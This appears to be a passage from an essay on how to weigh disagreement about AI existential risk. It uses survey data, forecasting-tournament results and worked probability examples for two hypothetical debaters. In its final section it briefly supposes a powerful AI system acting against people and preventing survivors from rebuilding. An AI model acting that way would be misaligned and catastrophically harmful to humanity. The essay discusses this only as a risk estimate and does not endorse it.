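People often call the other side biased instead of checking their own view. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers*, recalls that the philosopher Hilary Putnam kept his political views even though his colleague Robert Nozick disagreed, partly because he thought Nozick was biased. In debates about AI, both sides can make this charge with some justification. Ben can say that safety researchers chose their field because they were already frightened, and that their grants depend on the danger being real. Ana can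 say that people at AI companies are paid to build the systems they call safe.

Suppose 1,000 people read the arguments about AI and 100 come away worried. Half of the worried people take jobs in AI safety, compared with 2% of the others. The field then has 50 worried members and 18 unworried ones, so 74% of it is worried. AI companies hire 5% of the worried people and 20% of the others to build more capable models. They then have 5 worried employees and 180 unworried ones, so 97% of these employees are unworried. A newcomer to either workplace would find something close to a consensus, but it would be a poor guide to what the original 1,000 thought. The effect grows later as senior people hire and fund those who agree with them.

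Real surveys show gaps of this kind. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard talk about AI and extinction. Before the talk, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad was 40–60%. In a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers a similar question, the median was 5%. Kestin and Soares think self-selection probably raised the first figure, since the audience chose to attend, and may have lowered the second, since the researchers chose careers in AI. Unlike the question for researchers, the Harvard one also asked people to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded.

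None of this shows that either group is wrong, since people may join a field because they understood an argument that others missed. But Ana can't treat fifty colleagues who agree with her as fifty independent witnesses. Vavova says that Cohen could have worried less if he had reason to think students at Harvard were more influenced by their teachers than those at Oxford. Ana could likewise worry less if people in her circle changed their minds or argued with their leaders more often than people in Ben's. She would have to find this out without assuming that her own circle is right.

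### Were the worried people worse forecasters?

If people who expect catastrophe were bad at forecasting in general, Ben would have an independent reason to discount them. The 2022 persuasion tournament allows a partial check, because 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. On AI, both groups expected too little, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened:

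| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a test of difficult mathematics (MATH) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on a test of general knowledge (MMLU) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on a test of reading long texts (QuALITY) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results depended on the same improvement in language models. If we count them as a single result and use the averages, they favour the specialists' forecasts by about 2.5 to 1. If they were independent, the ratio would be about 65 to 1.

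The specialists were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. The specialists had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

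People's forecasting accuracy also had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk. So Ben can't dismiss worried people as poor forecasters, and Ana can't dismiss calm people for that reason either. On Elga's view, this gives each of them some reason to take the other more seriously.

It is not a strong reason. With at most 169 participants, the study would probably have missed a real correlation of 0.1. The questions also covered only about three years, which is too short for humanity's survival to favour Ana's view or Ben's. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. That rule would predict humanity's survival every year and be wrong only in the year of extinction. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback about such risks is slow and that good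 short-range substitutes are hard to find.

More of the questions can be answered in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and specialists gave it 9%. The answer will again mostly show how fast AI has advanced.

### False alarms and false reassurance

The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed many people in that decade, but far fewer than he expected. He was right that the population would keep growing quickly, but he underestimated how people would respond. Farmers grew much more food by planting new varieties of wheat and rice. Ben expects anyone with a fragile world view to make this mistake.

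Ana can respond with the example of Ben Bernanke, who as chairman of the US Federal Reserve told Congress in March 2007 that the damage from risky home loans seemed likely to be contained. Eighteen months later, the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed and the crisis became global. Bernanke knew that the loans were going bad, but he underestimated how far the losses would spread through the banks.

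Counting such cases on each side gives only limited evidence of how fragile the world is. When people act on a warning and prevent the disaster, as they did with the ozone layer, the warning can later look like a false alarm. Reassurances that prove correct are so ordinary that hardly anyone remembers them. And no list could include a false reassurance about human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

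Forecasts about AI are easier to score, because many of them include numbers and dates. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of progress with what various groups had expected. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important problems. Todd himself had put the chance of AI solving a famous problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

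Forecasters did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts in a survey with the results for 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where AI scored 20 percentage points higher than expected. Carlini (2025) found that his readers were too confident. He asked them for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answer to questions such as how AI would rank in a programming contest. Their ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half can be right, whatever happens. This was true of people who expected a lot from AI and of people who expected little.

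Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, approvingly quotes the view that people who warn of AI doom have been wrong almost without exception. But the sceptics have a worse record than they do on the speed of AI progress. Todd recalls that when Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, forecast the breakthrough in mathematics, Marcus called it "pure fantasy". That breakthrough doesn't show whether AI will do catastrophic harm.

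In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania separates the prediction that AI will improve very fast, which has come true, from the prediction that it will transform the world, which he thinks has not. Todd agrees that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far, but says that most forecasters, himself included, didn't expect one by now.

In a smaller case, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton was much less wrong about what AI could do than about how hospitals would respond. He said in 2016 that radiologists would no longer be reading scans within about five years. AI did learn to read them, and there are now around a hundred officially approved systems for it. But cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, so they still needed radiologists. Hinton also admits that he based his idea of the job on one former student who only interpreted scans (Townhall's *The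 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026)).

Forecasts of test scores are about what AI can do, while Ana and Ben disagree about how the world outside the laboratory, including the hospital, will cope with it. Ben can say that society has already absorbed more AI than almost anyone expected without much disruption, and Ana can reply that the real shock hasn't come yet and that faster progress leaves institutions less time to prepare. Someone who underestimated AI should expect society to be tested sooner, but has learned little about how well it will cope.

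### An hour at Harvard

The Harvard event also shows how quickly people's estimates can change. Nate Soares, who wants a global ban on advanced AI, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Soares and Kestin surveyed people before and after, and matched both sets of answers for 89 of the roughly 180 who came.

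The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. This makes the change sound larger than it was, since 54 of the 89 didn't change their answers at all. Of the rest, 29 moved up and 6 moved down:

| Familiar with the arguments beforehand | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderately | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
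| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The four groups had started with similar estimates. Newcomers also became much more confident in their answers, after about an hour.

The study had no comparison group, and one of the two people who ran it was arguing for one of the answers. Forty people answered only the first survey, and those the talk annoyed may have been the most likely to leave. Others may have given higher answers to be polite, although the poll was anonymous. The result for experts is based on only two people.

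Still, the pattern fits the other evidence. Reading headlines for a minute changed the public's answers about AI catastrophe, while eight weeks of argument barely changed the sceptical forecasters' views. The forecasters' response may be reasonable if they had already heard the arguments, since an argument should change a person's mind only the first time they hear it. It may also be that people who know a subject well have a position to defend. Both explanations may be true, and a survey like this can't separate them.

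Nobody gave a similar audience an hour of the best case for calm, so we can't tell whether newcomers move towards the truth or just towards the speaker's view. Ana can test this on herself by writing down her estimate, reading the best case for one side, and writing down her estimate again, then doing the same with the other side a month later. If each case moves her a long way towards its conclusion, her estimate depends mostly on what she read last.

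### Ana checks her estimate

Ana first splits her sense that the world is fragile into the four questions that "fragile" covers, and she already has a number for each. When she thinks of fragility, she pictures the empty shelves of 2020, which bear on whether society can absorb a shock. Her figure for that question is ten times Ben's. Her 40% chance that a collapse would be permanent is twenty times his, and she notices that she has no memories or evidence to support it.

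Next she writes down, without looking at anyone else's figures, the chance that each of three dangers other than AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. She gives 20% for nuclear war, 4% for engineered disease and 5% for natural disease. The superforecasters' medians were 4%, 0.8% and 1%, so each of her estimates is five times theirs.

This looks like a general tilt, because if she knew something special about nuclear weapons, only the first figure should stand out. Her figure for natural disease is the hardest to defend, since the disease specialists were slightly less worried than the superforecasters. She can't be sure the tilt is hers, as the superforecasters may all be too calm. But she has no reason of her own for the 5%, so she lowers it to 1% and looks for reasons behind the other two. If Ben's figures were all a tenth of the superforecasters', he should be equally suspicious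 of himself.

She then decides what would change each of her four original numbers, before she knows how things will turn out:

| Question | Ana's estimate | Would lower it | Would raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a far larger shock come? | 50% | Nuclear powers agree new limits on weapons and keep to them for ten years | A government uses a nuclear weapon |
| Would it bring down civilisation? | 50% | Several countries lose power for a week, but food and water keep flowing | A failure like this spreads to distant countries |
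| Would the collapse be permanent? | 40% | Historians find that isolated societies rebuilt as often as those with neighbours | They find that isolated societies rarely rebuilt |
| Will an unknown danger end civilisation? | 10% | AI advice becomes common, but failed plots get no more competent | Failed plots become more frequent and more skilful |

She has to be willing to revise her estimate in both directions. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that historians will find isolated societies rebuilt just as often, and that this would lower her estimate from 40% to 10%. If they find the opposite, she must raise it to about 53%, because her possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to her current one. If she would lower her estimate after good news but not raise it after bad news, she doesn't really believe 40% now.

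Last, she recalculates her estimate of AI risk using Ben's figures. She puts the risk from launching advanced AI at 10%, which she breaks down into a 40% chance that a powerful system acts against people, a 50% chance that it then brings down civilisation, and a 50% chance that the damage is permanent. If she uses Ben's 5% for the second step, the risk falls to 1%. If she also uses his 2% for the third, it falls to 0.04%. She has good reason to resist that last change, because an AI system, unlike a virus, might stop survivors from rebuilding.

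Her view of the world also affects how long she would wait. The table uses the earlier model of waiting, in which safety work removes a tenth of the AI risk each year and a successful launch ends all other danger:

| Figures | AI risk | Background risk per century | Best time to launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Ana's | 10% | 20% | After 15 years |
| Ben's background risk | 10% | 0.1% | After 66 years |
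| Ben's background risk and his chance of collapse | 1% | 0.1% | After 44 years |
| All Ben's, except the 40% | 0.04% | 0.1% | After 14 years |

The first and last rows give nearly the same wait, although in the last row waiting raises the chance of survival by less than 0.02 percentage points, far less than in the first. The numbers are invented, so the match is a coincidence, but it shows why Ana has to change her figures consistently. If she lowers her estimate of the risk from pandemics and war but forgets to lower her estimate of AI risk too, she will want to wait four times as long as before. Ben could make the opposite mistake by adopting her background risk but keeping an AI risk of 0.04%, which would make him want to launch today.
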